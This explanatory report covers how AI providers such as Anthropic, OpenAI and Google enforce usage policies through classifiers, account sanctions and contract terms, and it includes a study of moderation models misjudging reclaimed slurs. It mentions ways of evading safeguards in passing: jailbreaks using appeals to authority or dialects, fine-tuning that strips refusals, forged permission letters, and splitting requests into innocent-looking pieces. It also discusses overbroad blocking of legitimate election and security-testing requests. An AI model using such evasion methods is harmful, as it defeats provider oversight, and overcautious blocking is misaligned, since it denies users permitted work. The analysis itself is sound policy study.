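# How usage policies for AI models are enforced in large deployments

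## What a usage policy is and what enforcing it requires

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI company's rules for what people may and may not do with its models. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish one. They usually make it part of the contract that users accept when they sign up, as Anthropic does in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Enforcement is whatever the company does to make people follow the policy, from training the model to closing accounts.

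Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to create or distribute "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". The policy is only text on a web page, so someone can still ask the model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Unless Anthropic has trained the model to decline, put a filter in front of it or arranged to review the conversation afterwards, the person may well get the code without anyone noticing.

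A *provider* is a company that develops a model and offers access to it. A *customer* is a business or public body that buys access, often to build a product, and an *end user* is a person who uses the model directly or through a customer's product. Providers screen requests and outputs with *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that predict whether a text falls in a prohibited category.

Malware is difficult for a classifier to handle because so much of the knowledge is *dual use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic permits security testing on systems that the tester owns or has permission to probe, but a tester may ask for the same code as an intruder, in the same words. If the classifier blocks the tester, that is a *false positive*. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Meanwhile, an intruder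 may get through with a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites research in which appeals to authority and uncommon dialects both worked.

### How people reach a model

A provider's options for dealing with the ransomware request depend heavily on how the request reaches the model. Anthropic applies its policy to people using its own apps, developers whose software sends prompts and receives outputs directly through its API, customers of cloud companies and other authorised resellers, and end users of products that run on its model, Claude. When developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, anyone can also download them and run a copy.

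| Route | What the provider can see | What the provider can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | The account, the conversation, uploaded files | A response, a feature or the account |
| Direct programming access | Prompts and outputs under the customer's account | A response or the customer's account |
| A cloud reseller | Depends on who runs the model and on the contract | Depends on the same two things |
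| A customer's product | The customer's traffic, often without the end user's identity | The customer's access, and with it the product for everyone |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, once the copy runs on someone else's machine | Nothing |

A single provider's controls can vary from one type of deployment to another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes checking uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but it describes this check only for Anthropic's own products.

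Enforcement is harder for cloud companies that resell models, because they have their own usage policies and the policies of the models' developers conflict. Klyman found in 2024 that Amazon Web Services was distributing models from seven developers, including Amazon. To comply with every policy, it would have had to build a separate enforcement system for each one or apply the strictest version of each rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built such systems.

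When people use a model through a customer's product, the provider may not know what they are doing with it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from the companies deploying their models about how much people use them and for what. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, require a service to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but a company that only builds a model into an application doesn't need approval.

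Developers who publish weights give up nearly all of this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository, as of January 2026. Only 106 of them, or 21.2%, came with documentation that referred to a usage policy, and the developers often had no practical means of detecting misuse or remedying it. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, cite two examples of such misuse, WormGPT and FraudGPT, which are cybercrime tools made by further training open models. A policy can still restrain some users, but they were fairly unlikely to cause harm anyway. Klyman expects companies to comply for fear of legal trouble, and most individuals have no interest in the prohibited uses.

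### Stated rules and operational limits

A *stated rule* is a restriction that exists in writing, whether or not anyone can detect or stop a breach. An *operational limit* is a restriction backed by a working means of preventing a breach, or of detecting and sanctioning it. To tell which of the two a given prohibition is, one has to ask:

1. Who can see a breach?
2. Who can stop it?
3. What follows a breach?
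4. Who can change or waive the rule?

Anthropic bans malware on its own app. It can see the request because its classifiers run on the conversation, and it can stop the response. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The ban therefore looks like an operational limit, provided the classifiers work. If the same ban is in the licence of a downloaded model, in most cases only the person running the model can see the request or stop the response.

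Even a provider that detects every breach of a rule can change the rule or exempt some customers from it. Anthropic can rewrite its policy, and it offers adjusted safeguards to security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program. It also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions case by case. Users have no vote in these decisions. Klyman notes that in January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier.

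Some prohibitions are stated but not enforced, even on the provider's own app. Anthropic, for example, forbids people to submit AI-assisted work without proper permission. It can see an essay being written in a conversation, but the student breaks the rule only by handing the essay in, and only the school is in a position to notice that.

### The layers of enforcement

Providers work on a prohibited use at several points, beginning before anyone has typed a request.

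Developers commonly train models to refuse prohibited requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of sample answers steer the model towards some responses and away from others. Klyman reports that OpenAI also removed some policy-violating material from GPT-4's training data. Trained refusals remain in downloaded copies of a model, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can remove them. Researchers have done this through a provider's own API. Neumann and Jones cite a finding that in some models only about 3% of neurons are uniquely responsible for safe outputs, and they argue on that basis for filters that work independently of the model. They proposed these filters for open models, but anyone who has the weights can try to run the model without the filter.

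Providers test a model's training before release, and the results can change the enforcement measures that come after training. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once in real time, each built to detect one type of harm. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. These classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless conversations.

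Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. An influence operation, for example, may consist of a thousand political posts from fake accounts, each unremarkable on its own. To detect such misuse afterwards, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. Its investigators also compare account activity with outside reports and monitor forums where hackers gather.

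The usual sanctions on an account are a warning, a restriction, a suspension or a permanent ban. A banned person can try to open another account, so Anthropic also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups.

**Contract remedies.** Because the policy is part of a contract, breaching it can also have legal consequences, but how much a provider can rely on them depends on the contract's terms and the legal route it takes. Klyman thinks contract terms may restrain companies, whose lawyers dislike risk, but are unlikely to change what the average individual does.

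Providers combine these layers because a method that defeats one may not defeat the next. A classifier that checks the output can still catch a jailbreak that gets past the model's training. A user who splits a prohibited project into innocent-looking pieces over time may pass the classifier and be detectable only from the account's history. Combining layers also limits the harm from mistakes. A classifier judging one message has little context, so it makes sense for its verdict to trigger only a mild, reversible consequence, and to reserve bans for patterns that someone has investigated.

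More layers of enforcement also place a greater burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring requires the provider to process what users write, and Klyman warns that it could lead to privacy breaches where data protection is poor. Safety researchers particularly object because attacking a model to find its weaknesses looks exactly like misuse. None of the seven major developers in a study Klyman cites gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement.

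### From application review to monitoring

Employers, schools, websites and public libraries published usage policies for computers and internet access long before generative AI. Some libraries with 3D printers also forbid patrons to print guns. The public changelog of OpenAI's usage policy goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

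At that time OpenAI relied on checking applications in advance. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said that it would watch for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Most of what is described above belongs to this second approach, in which the provider gives people access and then monitors what they do. OpenAI's 2026 policy still requires advance approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for the intermediaries already mentioned.

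Governments have mostly asked for disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them under Annexes XI and XII, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains. Before those duties applied, Klyman noted that the documentation had to include any applicable usage policy but that the Act did not require companies to enforce it. China went further in July 2023, requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions or suspension of service.

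### What Klyman found in 2024

Klyman's survey remains a useful record of what companies had put in writing by April 2024. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American, and listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. He then marked which developers prohibited each use, counting a prohibition only where the wording was nearly identical.

The policies differed widely. Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common categories, each prohibited by 26 developers. Only seven developers explicitly mentioned weapons, and only nine explicitly mentioned political content. Klyman also measured how often two policies agreed across the 127 categories, counting them as agreeing on a category if neither mentioned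 it. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of the other developers on Amazon's cloud less than 60% of the time.

These numbers reflect how policies are worded and don't rank developers by strictness. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content in general terms, so even a developer that never mentioned child sexual abuse material had forbidden it. The comparison between open and closed developers is even less reliable. Klyman counted an average of 24.5 prohibited uses for developers that publish their weights and 20 for those that do not, and suggested that developers add rules more readily when nobody expects them to enforce them. Neumann and Jones made their own classification of the companies in Klyman's data as open or closed, grouped the rules by type of harm, and found that closed developers had more rules in most groups. They pointed to the difficulty of enforcement as a reason for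 open developers to write fewer rules. Because difficulty of enforcement could explain either result, it does little to settle which kind of developer prohibits more.

Klyman reported less about enforcement because companies had disclosed so little. He drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they make public. Of 14 developers, ten described at a high level how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suspected that some firms published policies partly as public relations, since a policy costs nothing if the company does not invest in enforcing it.

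In the next edition of the index, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to just over 40, though many of the questions and some of the companies had changed. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 disclosed which uses they prohibited. Anthropic scored 100% and Meta 40% on the wider group of questions about usage policies, which included the methods and frequency of enforcement. OpenAI published less about enforcement than it had before, though its actual enforcement may have been as strict or stricter. Its documentation for GPT-4 described human reviewers, automated detection and sanctions ranging from warnings to bans, whereas its documentation for the later model o3 mentioned little more than that the model could refuse to generate certain images.

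Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Outsiders cannot calculate what share of violations the company catches from the number of bans alone, because they would also need an estimate of the violations it misses.

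## Writing a rule that a system can apply

To enforce a rule across millions of conversations, a provider has to write one version for the people who must follow it and another as instructions that a classifier or human reviewer can use to decide cases. The two versions rarely cover exactly the same conduct, mainly because the public rule often depends on facts that nobody can determine from a conversation.

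### Three policies in force

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and is 17 pages long in the downloadable version (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). It has three tiers. The *universal usage standards* are prohibitions that apply to everyone, in 15 sections that range from weapons to sexually explicit content. The *high-risk use case requirements* set conditions on uses that Anthropic otherwise permits. For example, a business may have Claude rank job applicants or recommend whether to grant a loan, but a qualified person must review the recommendation and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. These conditions apply in 11 named areas, with separate ones for hardware that could injure someone. The *additional use case guidelines* cover particular kinds of product. Chatbots for the public must disclose that they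 are AI, and people who build or deploy agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are responsible for what the agents do.

OpenAI's policy took effect eight days later and is much shorter. Many of its prohibitions are only a few words long, such as "real money gambling" or "academic dishonesty". It goes into detail on one subject, the use of OpenAI's model outputs to train rival models, where it lists labels, scores, rankings, corrections and several other kinds of training material. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this passage as a clarification of existing restrictions.

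Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter still, with four headings and a closing clause that lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. It is dated 17 December 2024 and still had that date when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026. Google announced a rewrite of the policy in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, saying it was simplifying the language without adding rules or changing how it enforced them.

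The three companies differ in substance as well as length:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computers | Bans eight listed activities and exempts authorised security work | Bans the destruction, compromise or breach of another's system | Bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of services |
| Political campaigning | Bans deception, voter suppression and disruption, but not campaigning as such | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading claims about government or democratic processes |
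| Sexually explicit content | Bans it | Has no general ban, but bans non-consensual material and anything involving minors | Bans it, with possible exceptions |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Requires human review and disclosure in 11 areas | Bans automation without human review | Bans automated decisions that harm people's rights without human supervision |

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

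Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications and gives two main reasons for them. Claude had taken on longer and more independent work, so users needed examples of how the rules applied to that work, and Anthropic had seen new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

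Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns to its usage policy because it had caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the relevant rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section brings them together and covers both political and commercial deception. It also names the fairly new practice of publishing sites that pose as independent sources so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims.

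Other changes clarify what a rule covers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that the surveillance section now covers the analysis of data collected earlier, so a company that searches old chat logs to follow one person breaks the rule just as it would by tracking that person live. The weapons section now explicitly includes software for targeting and fire control. The policy also adds conditions for physical equipment and a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards the models themselves. Rijo found that Anthropic no longer counts automatically generated articles for publication as a high-risk use, as it did in the 2025 version.

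Cornelißen doubts that any clarification merely clarifies, because once the text states a restriction explicitly, a client or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it.

Rijo also compared the wording on enforcement. In the 2025 version, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it "learned" that a user had broken the rules, but now it need only "suspect" that the user may have. Anthropic also now states that a block does not by itself mean a violation. The old text provided only for blocking outputs when the user's input violated the policy.

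### What a breach looks like

How far a provider can automate a rule depends on where the evidence of a breach would be.

Sometimes a single request contains everything a classifier needs to apply a rule. A user who asks Claude for an erotic chat has broken Anthropic's rule by asking. Careful drafting can let a classifier apply more rules. Anthropic bans sexual content about minors even in fiction and roleplay, and it defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of local law, so the classifier doesn't have to work out whether the user is serious or where the user lives.

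Other breaches, like the influence operation made up of unremarkable posts, can be detected only by looking at many requests together. A single insult to Claude is not a violation, because the ban covers only sustained and needless abuse. The ban on coordinating several accounts to escape detection is an extreme case, because a system that examines one account at a time could never find a breach.

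A third group of rules depends on facts that are outside the conversation altogether:

- **Authorisation.** Anthropic permits a user to probe a computer system for weaknesses if its owner has agreed.
- **Consent.** Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent but allows fraud screening on a bank account whose holder has agreed to it. The request to analyse the transactions could be identical in both cases. OpenAI's rule against using a person's likeness without consent raises the same difficulty.
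- **Later use.** OpenAI's restriction on training rival models also applies when somebody obtains an output for an ordinary purpose and only later uses it as training data. At the time of the request there is nothing to detect.
- **Identity.** Anthropic bans hiding who paid for a message meant to sway public opinion. The text of the message won't normally reveal the sponsor.

All three groups include rules that depend on the user's intent. For example, Anthropic forbids compiling a dossier on someone *in order to* harass or intimidate them, and a user with that aim is unlikely to mention it.

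When a rule depends on a fact that doesn't show in the text, the provider can try to check the fact, make the customer responsible for it, or replace it with something that does show in the text. Anthropic has done the third with its rule against hacking.

### From a ban on hacking to four categories

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a separate section on attacks against computers and networks because its models were increasingly able to act as agents. In the current version, six of the eight listed activities are violations only if the user lacks authorisation. These six include finding or exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), bypassing security controls and intercepting communications. The wording of the bans on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding, does not include this condition. The section's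 exemption for authorised security testing also covers bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, use a different scheme. Anthropic trained them to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding an intrusion from security software | Block everything |
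| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system); turning a flaw into a working attack; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that existing tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
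| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, and treat any block as probably a false positive |

None of the four categories is defined by authorisation. Anthropic accepts that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, but the classifier receives only text. A professional tester can paste in a letter of permission from the system's owner, but an intruder can quickly forge a convincing one, perhaps with the model's help.

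Anthropic judges the activity itself rather than whether the user has permission to do it. It considers how much harm the activity can do and whether it helps attackers far more than defenders. Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and extracting data, but it blocks both because they are common in real attacks and the potential harm is high.

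The substitution produces errors in both directions, even when the classifier works as intended. A tester with a signed contract complies with the usage policy but still gets blocked. Someone who uses Claude to look for simple flaws in a stranger's website breaks the policy, since the owner never agreed, but the request may well go through because it falls in the low-risk category.

The line between high-risk and low-risk requests can also move while the policy stays the same. Whether a search for flaws counts as high-risk depends partly on what other widely available models can find, so as competitors improve, requests that Anthropic would have blocked could be reclassified as low-risk. The classifiers also don't cover everything in the written section. The policy forbids gaining access through social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or other ways in,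 but these classifiers exclude social engineering that involves no malware or other hacking. Anthropic covers some of the excluded subjects with separate classifiers and regards others as harmless.

Authorisation counts only through verified access, a programme in which the provider checks the user's identity and purpose before relaxing some of the safeguards.

### Labels and prompts

Once a provider has its categories, it can build them into a classifier in two main ways.

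One method is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Policy staff turn the rule into guidelines, people or models use the guidelines to label many texts as violating or acceptable, and the classifier learns to predict the labels of new texts. The trained classifier applies the patterns it found in the labels, rather than the written rule. If the labellers tended to mark every text containing a certain word as hateful, the classifier will probably learn to flag that word instead of learning the rule. To change the rule, the provider generally has to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

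The other way is to put the rule into a prompt. A language model receives the policy and the content, and judges whether the content violates the policy. Staff can revise such a rule in an afternoon by editing a paragraph. But the answer can depend on details irrelevant to the rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites research in which capitalisation, punctuation and the order of the examples in a prompt all changed how models performed. A policy also has to be short enough to fit in the prompt while covering many kinds of harm, so it inevitably leaves some cases for the model to decide.

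Existing moderation models combine these methods. ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a written policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on examples in 13 categories of harm but reports only whether something is harmful, not the category. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category.

Somebody has to choose the threshold score above which the system acts, and the wording of a usage policy doesn't determine it. Two companies could adopt the same rule and the same classifier but enforce noticeably different limits because they set different thresholds.

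### An audit of reclaimed slurs

In a November 2026 study, Chance and Chang tested whether moderation systems follow their own written rules. They used reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted and use among themselves with pride or affection. The same word can be friendly or hateful, so a system that only recognises the word will fail.

Chance and Chang took 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one racist, one anti-gay and one misogynist). At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. They then tested four moderation models (ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Omni-Moderation and Meta's LlamaGuard 3), four general-purpose models, and Perspective API, an older moderation service that is being retired. They ran each system that could follow instructions twice, first with a bare description of the task and then with explicit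 definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the racist slur, nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when they had the definitions.

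LlamaGuard 3 is the clearest case of a system departing from its written policy. The policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. On a fair reading, a friendly use of a slur among members of the group it targets does neither. But LlamaGuard 3 largely put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category, hate, and it flagged the racist and anti-gay slurs at high rates even when they were reclaimed.

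The definitions brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The researchers also added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for hateful posts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed posts from hateful ones. The larger fall for reclaimed posts may still reflect a small improvement.

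When models explained their decisions, they repeated the wording of the definitions whichever way they had decided. An explanation that quotes the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered by the prompt at all, so a platform that discovered their errors could not have corrected them by editing the prompt.

The audit has limits as evidence about AI providers. The models are old and mostly small, and today's best models might do much better. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but it was built for conversations with AI systems, and the researchers didn't prompt it to judge whether a slur was reclaimed. They counted each flag as a judgement of "derogatory". The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a single post often doesn't show. Part of the disagreement may therefore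 come from missing information, as with authorisation in security work, and a more capable model would lack that information too.

### Precise rules and broad ones

A broad prohibition can hinder legitimate work. An earlier, archived version of Anthropic's policy forbade promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Users complained that the restrictions got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and in 2025 Anthropic narrowed them to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. In 2026 it also dropped the general ban on personalised targeting.

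A broad rule can block many acceptable conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, while requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%. A classifier that blocked the whole subject would therefore stop roughly 250 acceptable conversations for each violation. The true ratio could be somewhat lower, because an analysis of conversations misses violations that depend on what people do afterwards.

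Precise rules also let people plan. A company that wants to build a medical product can learn from Anthropic's list that diagnosing a particular patient carries special duties, while explaining how a disease works does not. A charity that wants help with a letter to its member of parliament can learn much less from OpenAI's ban on "lobbying". Reviewers who work from a precise list are also more likely to treat similar users alike.

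The argument for broad rules is that nobody can list every harmful use in advance, and people who want to cause harm will look for gaps in any list. Anthropic's older, more general bans on deception already covered the fabricated news networks when the company discovered them. A 2023 list of specific tricks would probably have left out sites built to fool AI search. Detail can also make a rule harder to read. Anthropic's earlier section on law enforcement had so many exceptions for office and analytical tools that users struggled to tell what it permitted. In 2025 the company rewrote it in simpler language without changing its substance.

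A provider that publishes a broad rule still has to define it precisely before a system can apply it. A classifier cannot reliably apply Google's exception for substantial public benefit until someone specifies what counts as a benefit and how large it must be. If the provider does that in internal guidelines, users are subject to detailed rules that they cannot read. Anthropic lets users read its four cyber categories, but attackers can also use them to learn which kinds of request are likely to succeed. Blocking many of the requests that are close to the boundary reduces that advantage, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.

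Precise rules matter most where harmful requests resemble a much larger number of legitimate ones, as in politics and security. A general prohibition is still useful as a fallback for the specific ones, provided that a person reviews the case before the provider punishes anyone under it. Google comes close to this in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. The company commits to notifying users once it has confirmed a violation, and it lets them appeal if it restricts their account. Anthropic's new wording allows it to suspend a user on suspicion alone, which is riskier for the user when the rule is vague.

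## Making the rule binding in law: terms, licences and remedies

A provider controls the computers that run the model, so it can stop serving someone without relying on a contract. But it needs a contract to recover money from a person who broke the usage policy, and it needs carefully drafted terms to cut off a paying customer without breaking its own promises. Providers therefore write the policy into the agreements that users and customers accept.

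### From a web page to a contract

The first step is for the customer to accept the terms. For people who use Claude directly, Anthropic treats use as consent: "By accessing our Services, you agree to these Terms." For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when the business consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier.

A US court may ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes three arrangements that a federal appeals court distinguished that year. A *clickwrap* agreement, which the user must actively accept, is enforceable. A *browsewrap*, where the terms are only posted somewhere on the site, is not. A *sign-in wrap*, where a notice near the button tells users that continuing means agreeing, falls in between. ChatGPT used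 a sign-in wrap, and Claude required people to accept the terms when they created an account. But in October 2024 people could also use a version of ChatGPT without logging in, and it is less clear that they had agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley consider the notice requirements minimal and think any provider could meet them.

The second step is *incorporation by reference*, in which a contract names another document and makes it part of the agreement. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate the usage policy, a list of supported countries and terms for particular services. This lets the company revise its policy without renegotiating thousands of contracts. The commercial terms are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, and Anthropic has revised the usage policy since then.

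Customers have little say in such revisions. Anthropic can change the terms by posting an update 30 days before it takes effect, or immediately if the law has changed, but the changes can't apply retroactively. A customer that dislikes the new version can leave at any time. The terms also allow amendments signed by both parties, so a large customer may be able to negotiate its own agreement.

The third step is to reach people who have no contract with the provider. Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on Claude. A student who uses the app has agreed to the company's terms, but probably not to Anthropic's. Anthropic's commercial terms allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy, but a contract between Anthropic and the company can't by itself bind the student.

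Anthropic holds the company that deploys Claude responsible for all activity under its account, and can suspend it if *any* user breaks the rules. If somebody sues Anthropic because one of the company's users violated the policy, the company must defend the case and pay the judgment. It therefore has a strong incentive to copy the rules into its own terms and enforce them.

A *flow-down term* goes further and requires the customer to pass something on to its users. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims in Claude's answers without checking them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans to tell their users that they are accessing an administered service. Both are duties to give notice, and the standard terms don't expressly require a customer to make its users accept the usage policy.

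Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without express approval, and it keeps a direct agreement with customers who buy through someone else. Those who buy through the reseller Carahsoft accept a version of Anthropic's terms with the same clause on the usage policy. Anthropic's terms for customers who reached Claude through Google Cloud (2024) also required them to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the model. Such a clause gives Anthropic a right to ask about uses it may not be able to see.

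### What the provider has to prove

The remedies in Anthropic's commercial terms demand very different amounts of proof:

| Remedy | What Anthropic has to show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A reasonable belief that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy | It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed |
| Termination without cause | Nothing | 30 days' notice |
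| Termination for breach | A material (serious) breach, which it describes in a notice | The customer has 30 days to put it right |
| Damages | A contract, a breach and a loss that the breach caused | No lost profits or goodwill; a cap at the last 12 months' fees |
| Injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something | Usually, harm that money could not repair | It has to identify the defendant and persuade a court |

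Terminating for breach has little advantage over terminating without cause. Both take 30 days, and a customer accused of a breach can keep the contract by correcting the breach.

Damages are even less attractive. The parties must first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days, after which either can take it to an arbitrator, a private judge, in San Francisco or Dublin. Damages are capped at what the customer paid over the past year, so if a customer who paid $3,000 used Claude to write phishing emails, Anthropic could recover no more than that, however many people the emails defrauded. Contract damages also cover only the claimant's own losses, and most prohibitions in a usage policy protect other people. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover claims by third parties, so Anthropic could recover much more if a victim sued Anthropic first.

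An injunction suits this kind of harm better, and the commercial terms let either side seek one despite the arbitration clause. But once a provider has closed an account, it often has nothing left to ask a court for, unless the person keeps coming back or holds a copy of the model.

Providers enforce their terms by suspending accounts. They can do this within minutes, on a reasonable belief that a user has broken the terms, without knowing the user's real name or going to court. Suspending a customer also cuts off its end users, including those who never agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley found that no model developer had tried to enforce its terms through monetary penalties or an injunction. They give an example of a ban from the 2024 US presidential race, when OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had made a "clone" of the candidate Dean Phillips for a political action committee,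 so that voters could talk to it.

A customer has little redress for a mistaken suspension. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude all liability for losses that a suspension causes. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) shows that terms favouring the provider are common. All 86 generative AI tools it examined had online terms. A substantial majority of the terms required users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, ruled out negligence claims and strictly capped damages. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time.

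Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms and bans on class actions in 47%, compared with 66% and 65% in an earlier study of online terms in other sectors. Many of the arbitration clauses exempted disputes over intellectual property, which is unusual elsewhere. Anthropic's commercial terms are more balanced than many in the sample because the cap on damages protects both sides.

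Almost all the terms in the study required users to compensate the provider if they broke certain promises, such as a promise not to infringe copyright. Newman and Sawicki worry that this could ruin ordinary users who unknowingly infringe. They propose that legislators void some one-sided terms and penalise companies that use many of them together, because people may obey even a void term. Compensation clauses mostly protect the provider from the cost of misuse that has already happened. They are unlikely to deter many people, since hardly anyone reads them. Newman and Sawicki cite one study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

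### Why Henderson and Lemley doubt the terms would hold up

A software company can normally enforce a licence through copyright. Copying the program requires permission, which the company grants on certain conditions. If someone breaks a condition tied to that permission, the copying becomes infringement. This works even against people who never signed anything, because copyright binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably can't do the same, because they don't own a copyright in the things they want to control.

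The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and it generally doesn't count a prompt as enough input. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the requirement of a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Most developers also disclaim ownership of outputs or assign whatever rights they have to the user.

Copyright in a model's weights is harder to establish. An automated training process sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and the numbers work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. US copyright law doesn't protect procedures. A reasonable counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights are not. They offer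 this as a prediction about what courts will decide. Developers probably have copyright in the software that runs a model, but a user can run the weights with other software.

That leaves contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Under a doctrine called *preemption*, the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress had deliberately left free.

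Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it. Several other appeals courts follow this view.
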